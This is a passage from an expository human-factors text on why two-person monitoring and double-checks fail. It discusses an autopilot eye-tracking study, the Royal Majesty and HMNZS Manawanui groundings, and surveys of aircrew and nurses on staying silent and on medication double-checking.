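Two pilots provide the most protection if one watches what the other neglects. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tested whether they do this by tracking the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews from two British airlines as they flew normal arrivals in a simulator. Each pilot took both roles, with and without the autopilot. The table shows how long they looked at two displays over 375 seconds. The attitude display shows whether the aircraft's nose is up or down and whether its wings are level.

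| Pilot and display | Flying by hand | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying, attitude display | 212.8 seconds | 47.8 seconds |
| Pilot monitoring, attitude display | 58.5 seconds | 39.8 seconds |
| Pilot flying, navigation display | 18.0 seconds | 52.5 seconds |
| Pilot monitoring, navigation display | 36.4 seconds | 50.5 seconds |

When the autopilot was on, the pilot flying looked at the attitude display far less and at the navigation display more. The pilot monitoring shifted attention in the same direction instead of compensating. With the autopilot on, the two pilots did not differ significantly in the time they spent on either display. Jarvis concludes that both pilots in a crew can have the same weakness in monitoring, so both could miss the same information even though their displays are working.

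If the two pilots looked at the attitude display independently of each other, neither would have been looking at it for about 37% of the time when they flew by hand, and for about 78% with the autopilot on. Taking turns perfectly would have reduced the second figure only to about 77%, because both pilots looked at the display so little. Telling them to coordinate their glances would therefore achieve little unless at least one of them also looked more often.

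Pilots may not need to look at the instruments much more than they do when the autopilot is on. The autopilot is controlling the aircraft's attitude, and watching it do so takes time from navigation. British guidance advises pilots to monitor the instruments just as they would when flying by hand, but Jarvis doubts that this is realistic. He also criticises accident investigators who call a crew's monitoring "inadequate" when nobody has established what adequate monitoring would be.

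Total viewing time also doesn't show how long each gap lasted. If neither pilot is looking at the attitude display 78% of the time, but no gap lasts longer than five seconds, they will probably notice an unwanted bank soon after it begins. But the same total could include a full minute when both are studying the route. An airline setting a standard could measure the longest time that neither pilot looks at the display, and compare it with how long an aircraft would take to get into trouble if the autopilot failed.

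## Accident investigations

Unlike observers on ordinary flights and hospital wards, accident investigators start with a failure and work back to the checks that could have caught it. Their reports describe what experienced crews did when they had lost track of what an automated system was doing and their own lives were at risk.

Two ships ran aground after their officers misunderstood an automated system. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the navigation equipment failed and nobody noticed for a day and a half. On HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand naval ship, the equipment was working but the crew thought it had failed.

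### A loose cable on the Royal Majesty

The passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At 10:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal about ten nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it to be (*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, 1997). Nobody was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

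Fifty-two minutes after departure, a cable came loose from the antenna of the ship's GPS receiver. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and compass heading, without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot did not detect the switch and kept steering by these estimates while the wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest. The ship drifted 17 miles in 33 and a half hours, or about half a mile an hour. At its speed of 14 knots, that is only two degrees off course, which nobody on the bridge would have felt.

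The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second, then continuously displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant. They also read the ship's coordinates from that screen every hour to plot them on a chart, so they would have used it more than 30 times. Each officer testified that he had not seen the letters, but the crew noticed them immediately after the grounding. An officer who wants only the two coordinates has little reason to read the rest of the screen. Similarly, some students in the life-support experiment opened the right readings without taking them in.

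Each equipment maker assumed that the other's product would handle a failure. Raytheon, which made the receiver, programmed it to mark its data as invalid during dead reckoning, and expected any device that used the data to read the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver to send only GPS positions, and expected the data to be blank or frozen after a failure, so it did not program the autopilot to read the mark. The receiver could also have triggered a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

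### Five reasons to think the ship was on course

The officers relied on a different alarm to warn them of bad positions. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and compared it with the receiver's. According to an NTSB letter about the accident, if the two were more than 200 metres apart, the autopilot sounded a loud alarm and displayed a warning. This comparison was a real check while the satellites were supplying positions. But once the cable had come loose, the receiver and the autopilot were doing the same calculation with the same speed and compass readings, so their positions agreed closely even when both were 17 miles off.

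The officers had learned from experience to trust this alarm. The GPS trouble they knew about, which they called "chopping", made the map on the radar screen move erratically and set off the alarm. They could easily have concluded that GPS failures always set it off, because they would not have learned of any that didn't. The NTSB calls this habit of relying on a backup alarm in place of the instrument it is meant to back up "primary/backup inversion". It gives another example from 1987, when a Northwest Airlines jet crashed near Detroit while trying to take off with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew had apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking them.

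The captain of the Royal Majesty supervised his officers closely. He telephoned or visited the bridge two to four times in a typical watch, made the officers plot positions by hand, and asked about particular buoys. On the last evening he had five reasons to think the ship was on course, but none of them was valid.

| What reassured the captain | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Positions plotted by hand on the chart | Coordinates read from the GPS receiver |
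| A map on the radar screen that showed the ship on its planned track | The same receiver |
| No position alarm | Two estimates made from the same speed and compass readings |
| The chief officer's report of the first buoy | A radar echo that he identified by its GPS position |
| The second officer's report of the second buoy | No sighting, only a look at the GPS |

When the officers plotted positions by hand, they only copied the receiver's output onto paper, so the chart was bound to match the electronic map. The plotting probably looked like an independent check because a person did it with a different tool. The captain would have had one if he had told his officers to plot every other position from a different source.

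The ship carried several other sources of information:

| Independent source | What it could have shown | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, which finds a position from radio stations on land | The ship's true position | The officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed |
| Depth alarm | Water far shallower than expected, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | It was set to 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3 |
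| Radar at a range of 12 miles | Nantucket, where the officers expected open sea | One radar was off and the other was set to 6 miles |
| Two lookouts | Lights on Nantucket and discoloured water ahead | The second officer acknowledged their reports but did nothing |

The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with Loran-C at 5 pm and 6 pm, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. But at about 7:20 pm the ship was probably passing a buoy about 17 miles west of its route, so at 6 pm the two systems should have disagreed by roughly 15 miles, with Loran-C showing the ship to the west. The NTSB found no evidence that Loran-C had malfunctioned, and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The chief officer may have misremembered, like the pilots in the 1998 simulator study who recalled seeing confirming information that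 wasn't there.

### What the officers told their captain

That afternoon the captain asked the chief officer to call him when he saw the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At about 6:45 pm the chief officer found an object on the radar at the time, bearing and distance he expected. He could not see the buoy because of glare from the setting sun. The object was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. At 7:30 the captain telephoned, and the chief officer told him that the ship had passed the buoy ten minutes earlier. The captain asked whether he had detected it on radar but not whether anyone had seen it, and the chief officer said yes without mentioning that nobody had.

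The chief officer had some reason to be confident. A radar echo does not depend on GPS, and if a stray object would appear in the expected place by chance only one time in 50, an echo there is good evidence that the ship is on course. But the radar could show only that something was there, and the chief officer relied on the GPS to identify it. The captain sensibly asked how the buoy had been detected and got a true answer, but he also needed to ask how the chief officer knew which buoy it was.

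The second officer took over at 8 pm, and the chief officer did not tell him how he had identified the first buoy. The second officer never saw the next one. The captain's standing orders required him to report not seeing it, but he told the captain he had seen it, first by telephone at 9:45 and again on the bridge at about 10. Not seeing the buoy was the best clue that the ship was off course, and his answers instead gave the captain more reason to believe it was on course. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. He probably thought his answer was harmless, because he was sure the ship was in the right place. The NTSB concluded that he had deliberately misinformed the captain.

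The captain testified that he did not verify the ship's position on this visit because his officers had reported both buoys and the map showed the ship on its track. This is unusually direct evidence that a colleague's assurance can stop someone from checking. However, he was explaining his own conduct after an accident, and citing his officers' reports was a natural defence. He might not have looked at Loran-C even without those reports. According to the NTSB, he seemed to rely on the automated system as much as his officers did, made no comparisons himself and did not ask for any. But if an officer had reported a missing buoy, he would at least have had a reason to check.

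At about 8:30 pm one of the lookouts reported a yellow light, and shortly afterwards both reported several high red lights. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. The captain came to the bridge soon afterwards and stayed for several minutes, but nobody told him about the lights. Just after he left the bridge for the last time, at about 10:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged that report too, and the ship sailed through the water. The lookouts had told the officer in charge, and going to the captain would have implied that the officer was ignoring them. With a rule like the airlines' script for unanswered calls, the lookouts might have gone to the captain.

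A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates why the missing buoy and the red lights should have worried the second officer. Suppose he began the watch believing there was one chance in 10,000 that the ship was miles off course. On a normal night, suppose he would miss the buoy one time in 20 and see the red lights, which stood about 30 miles from the traffic lanes, one time in 100. If the two clues are unrelated on a normal night and both are certain when the ship is that far off course, together they raise the chance to about one in six. Two moderately unusual events can therefore outweigh a great deal of confidence in a machine, and a one-in-six chance easily justifies a minute's look at the Loran-C. He seems instead to have explained away the missing buoy and ignored the lights.

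In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the second officer but also cited the other watch officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them properly, and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. The board recommended that Raytheon design alarms that continue until somebody silences them, and that STN Atlas design systems to compare several independent position receivers. The Royal Majesty's autopilot already received positions from both GPS and Loran-C, but was designed to use only one at a time.

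### The Manawanui's autopilot

On 5 October 2024, the Manawanui was surveying uncharted water near a reef off the south coast of Upolu, in Samoa. Its steerable propellers, called azimuth thrusters, could be controlled by hand or by the autopilot. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the last minutes before the grounding from a recorder that stored bridge conversation and thruster movements. The officer of the watch had charge of the ship, and a supervisor was there to oversee safety during the survey.

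| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The ship goes into autopilot on a heading of 340°, towards the reef |
| 18:14:47 | Someone uses the controls to order a turn to the right, but the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:57 | The officer of the watch tells the supervisor that there is "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders reverse thrust at 80% power |
| 18:17:20 | The captain arrives and hears that the ship is not stopping at full astern |
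| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef for the first time, at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot |

The ship caught fire after the crew abandoned it, and sank the next morning. All 75 people aboard survived.

The officer of the watch and the supervisor quickly noticed that the ship was not responding to their commands, but they did not notice why. Either a thruster fault or an engaged autopilot would have stopped the ship from turning, so they would not necessarily have found the cause by watching the ship more closely.

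The crew then acted on the wrong explanation. The autopilot kept the thrusters pointing ahead, but the thrusters still responded to orders for more power, so the ship sped up towards the reef when the officer ordered full power astern. Its speed rose from about 6 knots to nearly 11 before it struck, roughly tripling its kinetic energy.

The crew had a simple check available, since the first action for a thruster failure was to take the ship out of autopilot. This step is well designed because it works whether a thruster has failed or the crew wrongly believes one has. According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the procedure should have prompted the crew to check that the ship was under manual control, but "this check did not occur."

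The check would probably have saved the ship. When the crew disengaged the autopilot, the thrusters responded again within about 20 seconds. If the officer had disengaged it when he first reported no steering, he would have regained control more than a minute and a half before the ship struck. At 6 knots, that would have left at least 300 metres to turn or stop.

### How the crew came to share the wrong explanation

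No colleague on the recording assured the officer of the watch that the autopilot was off, but the people on the bridge kept suggesting remedies for a thruster failure. The supervisor proposed using the bow thruster, then turning the other way with the help of the wind and sea, and then agreed to full astern. Each suggestion was reasonable if the thrusters had failed, but each made it a little harder to go back and ask whether they had, which is how two people can reinforce each other's mistake without either giving the other any assurance.

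The captain arrived 39 seconds before the first impact, and the officer told her that he had full astern on and the ship was not stopping. This was in effect a primed check, because he gave her a conclusion along with the problem. If he had said "I've ordered a turn and full astern, and the thrusters aren't following", she might have been more likely to ask which mode they were in. But with so little time, she could hardly be expected to start the diagnosis again.

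The crew had more time and more people after the grounding but still took nearly ten minutes to find the cause. The captain asked someone who understood the system to look at it. An officer certified for the ship took over the thruster controls. The crew tried a backup control but got no response. By then the officer of the watch had shut down the engines, which may have made the fault harder to diagnose, because thrusters without power would not respond in any mode. At 18:27:34 the recorder picked up someone asking, "do you want to take it out of auto now?" It isn't clear from the wording whether the speaker had just thought of the autopilot or had assumed the others knew it was on.

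It was also easy to lose track of the ship's mode. The court judged that the ship switched between autopilot and manual control four times in the nine minutes before it settled on its final heading. The published timeline includes no callouts of these changes, and the court had to infer them from how the thrusters moved. Under autopilot, the right thruster did most of the steering while the left one pointed straight ahead or astern. On an airliner, pilots following "Verbalize, Verify, and Monitor" would have said each change aloud, giving the supervisor a chance to keep track.

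The court also doubted whether the supervisor could provide a useful second check. The supervisor's role was not clearly defined, though people commonly understood it to include safety. The supervisor had not completed all the training on the thrusters. Neither the supervisor nor the captain held the certificate for officers who know a particular ship's systems. The officer of the watch held one, but the court decided he had not been eligible for it because he had not completed the required courses. All three therefore had gaps in their training on this ship and could all miss the same problem.

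A second person can also distract the first. The officer of the watch told the court that a question from the supervisor had distracted him. The recorder captured the two of them discussing drills for machinery breakdowns 28 seconds after the ship went into autopilot for the last time, though he may have meant a different conversation. The court thought that the question should not have distracted him, but that the supervisor could have picked a better moment to ask it. The crew had planned drills for engineering failures that morning, but dropped them because the ship was too close to the reef.

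The court of inquiry into the grounding of HMNZS Manawanui in Samoa attributed it to "a series of human errors". It found that the crew had put the ship on a heading towards land and had not disengaged the autopilot, and it found no evidence of a steering or control failure. The court identified twelve further factors, including training, supervision, haste and poor risk management, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025).

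### Evidence from people with something to lose

The account of what was said on the Royal Majesty's bridge depends largely on officers describing their own conversations at a hearing a few days later. On the Manawanui's bridge, a recorder captured the words and the thruster movements to the second. The difference matters because witnesses may misremember or have reason to protect themselves. The Otago Daily Times' *Charges laid over sinking of HMNZS Manawanui* reported that three naval officers faced a court martial. One of the charges, negligently causing a ship to be lost, carries up to two years in prison, according to Samoa News' *Naval officers charged over HMNZS Manawanui sinking*.

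A recording can show that nobody mentioned the autopilot, but not whether somebody thought of it and kept quiet. The court heard competing evidence about the cause and made its findings on the balance of probabilities, accepting whatever seemed more likely than not. That standard is sensible for learning from an accident, but it leaves more room for error than the standard for a criminal conviction. Even the reported distance the ship travelled after hitting the reef changed, from about 635 metres in the Defence Force's first account to 365 in the final report.

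### Hindsight

Readers of the Manawanui transcript already know that the autopilot was on, so every other suggestion from the bridge looks foolish. The officers had about two minutes to find the answer, and the machine was behaving much as it would if it were broken. A researcher could test how obvious the answer was by giving other naval officers the same information, up to the moment when the officer reported no steering, without telling them the outcome. If most of them also suspected the thrusters, the ship and the training would explain the mistake better than the people on watch would.

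The NTSB avoided hindsight bias in at least one part of its Royal Majesty investigation. At 8:42 pm, almost two hours before the grounding, a fishing boat radioed the cruise ship and gave the ship's position, which was about 17 miles from where the second officer thought he was. The NTSB judged that it was reasonable for him not to respond, although in hindsight the call looks like a warning he ignored. The English calls did not sound urgent and were mixed with conversation in Portuguese, and an officer who heard a distant position had no reason to think it was his own.

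Criticism is less likely to depend on hindsight when it rests on a rule that existed before the accident. The captain of the Royal Majesty had ordered his officers to tell him if they didn't see a buoy, and the New Zealand navy had told its crews to disengage the autopilot first. Both steps were required before anyone knew the outcome. By contrast, the blue and white water seems like a sign of a shoal ahead partly because the Royal Majesty hit one.

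But broken rules can also mislead investigators, because crews break rules on uneventful days too. Pilots on the 60 ordinary flights that Berman observed skipped an average of nearly two required verifications per flight. If those omissions were spread randomly, about 85% of flights would have had at least one. An investigator of a crash caused entirely by a cracked engine part would probably find a skipped verification too. To show that the omission mattered, the investigator has to explain how the missing check would have prevented the accident. The NTSB could do this for the crew's failure to check the Loran-C, which gave the ship's correct position at the site of the grounding.

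### Successful checks leave no report

Accident reports can be accurate and still mislead readers about how often officers cross-check, because they cover only the voyages on which checking failed. For example, if a GPS receiver failed silently on 100 voyages, officers might compare it with another source on 95 of them, find the fault and correct the course, while the other five ships ran aground. Investigators would then write five reports, all describing officers who failed to cross-check, and someone who read only those reports could conclude that officers never do.

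The same problem affects evidence about colleagues. When an officer correctly reports seeing a buoy and the captain takes his word for it, the captain saves time and there is nothing to investigate. Accident reports contain only the occasions when accepting someone's word went badly. They also tend to describe many failures at once, because a ship with several safeguards usually runs aground only if most of them fail together, and this can make an ordinary crew look unusually careless.

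The NTSB argued that poor monitoring of automation was nothing new. It cited three airline accidents between 1972 and 1985 in which pilots failed to monitor their instruments during automated flight. These accidents show that the behaviour has occurred in different crews and on different aircraft, but even a longer list would not show how often it occurs, because nobody counted the automated flights on which pilots neglected their instruments and landed safely, or those on which they caught a fault.

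Accident cases can still disprove general claims. The Royal Majesty case shows that trained officers can overlook a warning on a screen they read every hour. It also counts heavily against the claim that people will check a machine carefully when their own lives depend on it. This makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory results on the grounds that students have nothing at stake. Accident cases also reveal combinations that an experimenter might not think of, such as an alarm that compares two copies of the same mistake.

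### Missing comparisons

The Manawanui court defined a contributing factor as one that made the accident more likely. A single accident cannot by itself establish that a factor did this. Suppose that in 80% of accidents a colleague had said beforehand that everything was fine. If colleagues say the same on 80% of safe voyages, their assurances have no connection with accidents. If they say it on only 20% of safe voyages, the odds of an accident are 16 times as high when somebody has given an assurance as when nobody has. Even then, the assurance may not be the cause, because people may reassure each other more when conditions are already difficult.

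Some of the factors the court listed are better supported than others. The training gaps plausibly contributed to the grounding, since an officer who knew the thrusters well would have been more likely to suspect the autopilot. But other naval ships may have sailed safely with equally large gaps. The effect of the supervisor's question is even harder to judge, because bridge staff presumably ask each other questions on every watch.

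Voyage recorders could supply some of the missing comparisons. With the crews' agreement, a navy could randomly sample recordings from routine surveys and count how often officers announced a change between autopilot and manual control, and how often a colleague confirmed it. It could also count how often a ship failed to respond to an order, and note what the crew checked first. If crews nearly always announced mode changes, the lack of an announcement on the Manawanui would stand out as a likely cause of the accident. But punishing one crew would leave the same weakness on other ships if crews hardly ever announced these changes.

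## Surveys and interviews on why people do not check

Researchers have to ask people to find out whether they had a doubt and kept quiet. Their questions often cover safety concerns or double-checks in general, so applying the answers to automated systems requires some inference.

### Silence among airline crews

In January 1989, an engine failed on a British Midland Boeing 737 and the pilots shut down the other one by mistake. According to HuffPost, the smoke in the cockpit then cleared, so they thought they had solved the problem. Flight attendants and passengers could still see flames coming from the failed engine, but nobody told the pilots. The cabin crew could have helped without understanding engines, by saying which side the flames were on. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England, and 47 people died.

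Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, asked 1,751 pilots and cabin crew about past occasions when they could have spoken up about safety. Crew members said they had stayed silent on half of those occasions. HuffPost reports instead that 48% of crew members had stayed silent at least once, which would be a much milder finding. It also says the researchers used company email for the survey, which may have made some people cautious about what they admitted.

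The blog post *Speaking Up?* (2017) reproduces the study's figures for each role, including pursers (chief flight attendants). Each person recalled one occasion and could give several reasons.

| Role | Spoke up, on average | Most common reasons for staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | 87% | Damaging a relationship (53%), negative effect on others (24%), conflict between safety and efficiency (21%) |
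| First officer | 31% | Damaging a relationship (43%), futility (33%), getting a bad name (29%) |
| Purser | 28% | Conflict between safety and efficiency (70%), punishment (67%), time pressure (41%) |
| Flight attendant | 58% | Punishment (81%), futility (51%), damaging a relationship (42%) |

These figures are second-hand, but their average, weighted by group size, is 52%, which is consistent with the published abstract. *The effects of psychological safety and employee voice behavior* gives the same three main reasons for flight attendants.

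Flight attendants have the lowest rank, yet they said they spoke up about twice as often as pursers, who supervise them, so rank alone does not explain the differences. Perhaps flight attendants usually take a concern to the purser, while pursers and first officers must take theirs to the captain. Only 11% of first officers gave the difference in status as a reason for staying silent, but some of the other reasons may be effects of rank. A first officer who expects the captain to ignore him might well choose "futility" instead of "status".

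The reasons also need different remedies. Assertiveness training might help a first officer who fears spoiling a working relationship, but it would do little for a purser who thinks raising a concern will delay the flight.

Silence on this scale could cancel most of the benefit of a second pilot. Suppose a captain fails to notice 10% of her own errors, and the first officer notices 90% of those. If he always speaks up, 1% of her errors go uncorrected, compared with about 7.2% if he speaks up 31% of the time. The real loss may be smaller, because pilots may keep quiet mainly about minor things.

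The answers roughly fit Dismukes and Berman's jumpseat observations, in which monitoring captains caught 2.3 times as large a share of deviations as monitoring first officers. If both had noticed the same share of deviations and spoken up as often as the surveyed pilots said they did, the ratio would have been 2.8. The comparison is crude because the studies covered different airlines and the surveyed pilots rated themselves on a scale from 0 to 100. Still, the rough match makes it more likely that some of the first officers on those flights noticed deviations and kept quiet.

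These figures leave out anyone who accepted a colleague's assurance and so never had a doubt to suppress.

### What nurses count as a good double-check

Schwappach, Pfeiffer and Taxis (2016) surveyed cancer nurses at three Swiss hospitals for *Medication double-checking procedures in clinical practice*. Of the 389 nurses who received the questionnaire, 274 returned it. David Schwappach worked for the Swiss Patient Safety Foundation, which has no obvious stake in whether hospitals keep double-checks.

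When Schwappach and his colleagues asked the nurses to choose the essential feature of a good double-check, 54% chose two people checking together and 22% chose two people making the same checks one after the other. Only 24% chose a person repeating a step without knowing her colleague's result, which ISMP considers essential.

The nurses also rated five checking procedures, and tended to prefer the ones that revealed errors least often. They gave an average of 6.0 out of 7 to a joint check in which two nurses read the order and the bag's label to each other. Among nurses whose units used this check, 25% said it revealed an error or inconsistency at least several times a month. A repeated single check of the order and the bag averaged only 3.9, although 45% of its users said it revealed something that often. The other three procedures followed the same pattern. Nurses evidently value the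 joint check for something besides the errors it finds. It isn't necessarily worse at finding them, because it may come after other checks have removed most of them.

One possibility is reassurance. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) also reported, in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, that 95% of the same 274 nurses found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared, and 49% agreed that a double-check shares responsibility. That comfort is a real benefit for someone who handles highly toxic drugs every day, but one would also expect it to encourage social loafing.

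Fifteen per cent of the nurses said that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, while 30% said that some of their colleagues did. The gap doesn't prove that the nurses judged themselves too kindly, though they may have. If one nurse in a unit of 20 is known to rely too much on the second person, the other 19 can all truthfully say that some colleagues do.

The nurses also had practical complaints. Hurry and interruptions each interfered with good checks for 78% of them (many gave both answers), and trouble finding a colleague did so for 53%. Double-checks also caused interruptions, since 59% of the nurses had to stop their own work at least once a day to help with someone else's check. Adding a check for one patient may therefore distract a nurse who is preparing a drug for another. Even so, 78% thought their unit did about the right number of checks, and only 5% wanted fewer.

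Habit may explain much of this support. Nurses whose units routinely used a procedure had 17 times the odds of judging it suitable, compared with nurses whose units didn't use it. Nurses in an earlier Australian study strongly opposed single-checking before their hospital introduced it, but a year and a half later they welcomed it and felt more accountable. Only 34% of the Swiss nurses thought technical solutions such as barcode scanning would be better than a human double-check, though nurses who had used scanners believed less strongly in double-checks. A hospital shouldn't take nurses' support for a check as evidence that it works, or their opposition to a new one as evidence that they could never get used to it.

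### Asking a senior colleague

Nurses may avoid asking for a check because the request could sound like distrust. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes a study at a New Zealand children's hospital in which junior nurses hesitated to ask senior nurses because they worried about annoying them or seeming to question their expertise.

In focus groups at an Australian children's hospital, nurses said they were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in the other nurse. If people ask for a check mainly when they doubt a colleague, the colleague may be right to take the request as a sign of doubt. A nurse who asked all her colleagues for a check every time would avoid sending that signal, but she would take up a lot of their time.

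Junior nurses also have trouble checking when a senior colleague asks them to. *Identifying barriers and enablers for a robust independent second check of medication* reports four focus groups with 29 nurses from British intensive-care units. One participant described showing a drug to a new nurse who said "yup, yup", and then having to ask whether she wanted to look at the prescription. The article suggests that the new nurse may have been too stressed by her own work to concentrate, or may have assumed that an experienced colleague was unlikely to make a mistake. She might also have been afraid to disagree, but permission to speak up would not help with the other two problems.

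Another participant said she wouldn't question the dose too much if the patient wasn't hers. A third said she would be more vigilant if hers were the only signature. These are fairly direct descriptions of shared responsibility weakening a check, though people can be wrong about how they would behave. The pharmacists who ran the groups also investigated medication incidents at the hospital, so the nurses had reason to be discreet, but they spoke frankly about departing from policy. They said that in emergencies they gave the drug first and showed a colleague the vials afterwards.

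Some people keep quiet to protect a colleague. In *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, an interview study of cancer staff, 20 people said the main barrier to voicing a concern was the risk of exposing or humiliating someone in front of patients or co-workers. They could raise some concerns later in private, but not one about a drug already running into a patient. A junior doctor said it would be too late by the time they had worked out how to put a concern to the head of the department. A fixed phrase, like those the FAA wants airlines to script, would save that time.

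Trainees do not necessarily become more confident about speaking up as they gain seniority. A doctor in *'If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up'* said that trainees with only a year left tell themselves to say nothing. Staff who believe that speaking up is futile are sometimes right. A hospital worker in *Organizational determinants of psychological safety and occupational stress in healthcare* pointed out a repeated error in supply handovers and got the reply "just focus on my work", which assertiveness training for that worker would not have changed.

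### When answers and behaviour differ

People can fail to notice patterns in their own checking. In a 2012 survey at a British children's hospital, 45 of 48 nurses saw no difference between weekdays and weekends in how well staff kept to double-checking. Observers on the same four kinds of ward that year found that nurses kept to it significantly better at weekends. The researchers attributed this to fewer interruptions, which 41 of the 48 nurses had named as a barrier to double-checking.

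Small changes in wording can also produce very different answers. About 7% of the Swiss nurses said that, at least several times a week, scheduled checks were superficial, incomplete or missed, but 28% agreed when the same questionnaire asked whether the double-check was often a superficial routine. A hospital can't work out from either figure how many of its checks are superficial.

Self-reports of independent checking also deserve caution. Depending on the procedure, 37% to 51% of the Swiss nurses whose checks involved counting or calculating said that the second nurse didn't know the first one's result. The British observers saw independent checks of dose calculations in fewer than a third of cases, and in Sydney independent checks of any kind were rarer. Nobody compared the same nurses' answers with their behaviour, so practice may actually have been better in Switzerland.

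*An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* lists questionnaires about speaking up that variously ask about attitudes, intentions, imagined situations or past behaviour. Ninety per cent of the Swiss nurses said they could give critical feedback to a colleague who was inattentive during a double-check, but a nurse who honestly believes this may still keep quiet the next time it happens.

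Even if people accurately remember their reason for skipping a check, it may not be what caused them to skip it. A nurse who skipped a check on a busy morning may blame the rush, but she might have skipped it on a quiet morning too. A hospital could test this by adding an extra nurse on randomly chosen shifts and seeing whether the other nurses did more of the required checks. If they didn't, lack of time was probably not the main obstacle.

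A hospital that wants to know whether its staff feel pressure to follow an AI system's alerts could ask about specific cases rather than about pressure in general. It could ask each nurse about the last alert she disagreed with, what she did about it and what she expected to happen if she overrode it. It should also ask about the last alert she took seriously but a colleague dismissed, because staff can also be pressured to ignore alerts. An outside researcher would probably get franker answers than the manager who bought the system.

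### Attempts to change what people do

For decades, airlines have used crew resource management, team training that includes teaching junior crew to raise concerns. Bienefeld and Grote note that silence persisted, and HuffPost reports that the airline they studied trained its crews well above the usual standard. Untrained crews might have stayed silent even more often, so this doesn't show that the training failed. An airline could measure the training's effect by randomising which crews took a course first. An instructor could then make a deliberate mistake in the simulator, and researchers could count how many pilots in each group challenged it.

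Crew may also speak up more when leaders invite their views. *Speaking Up in Ad Hoc Multiteam Systems* (2020) surveyed 1,490 aircrew at a European airline. Those who saw their leader as inclusive tended to feel psychologically safe, meaning they didn't expect to be punished or embarrassed for speaking up. Those who felt safer also reported speaking up more within their own team. This is an association, and the effect could partly run the other way, since people who are thanked for speaking up are likely to think well of their leader. Salazar's randomised trial is better evidence that a leader's manner changes behaviour.

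The survey found a different pattern for speaking up between the cabin and the cockpit. Pursers who felt safer within their own team spoke up to the cockpit crew more often, but whether they saw the captain as inclusive had no effect. If feeling safe is what leads pursers to speak up, good relations among the cabin crew may do more to bring a warning forward from the cabin than a captain's friendly briefing.

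Staff on two American hospital rehabilitation units received training and stickers for the second nurse to sign after checking an insulin dose. Documented double-checks rose from 35% to 72% in about four weeks, though the stickers may have improved the paperwork more than the checking.

The result was much worse in a Malaysian intensive-care unit for newborns, where observers secretly watched nurses before and after a programme of feedback, lectures, posters and a standard procedure. Before the programme, a second nurse checked the calculation for 149 of 188 doses. A year after those first observations, this happened for only 8 of 169. The researchers blamed a shortage of available colleagues and a reluctance to interrupt them. The programme probably didn't cause the drop, since staffing or workload could have changed during the year, but it clearly didn't make up for the lack of available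 colleagues.

An American children's hospital had more success with infusion pumps in its radiology department, where staff had not been checking each other's programming. Over about six months, the hospital tried a series of small changes. It gave staff reminders and regular feedback, changed the electronic record, and made the check part of the pause the team already took before each procedure. Two-person checks rose from none to 90%, and staff caught four programming errors before the drug reached a patient. More than 90% of cases started without delay. The hospital had no comparison group and made many changes together, so it is hard to say which ones worked. But using the existing pause had an obvious advantage, because the second person was already there and nobody had to seem distrustful by asking for a check.
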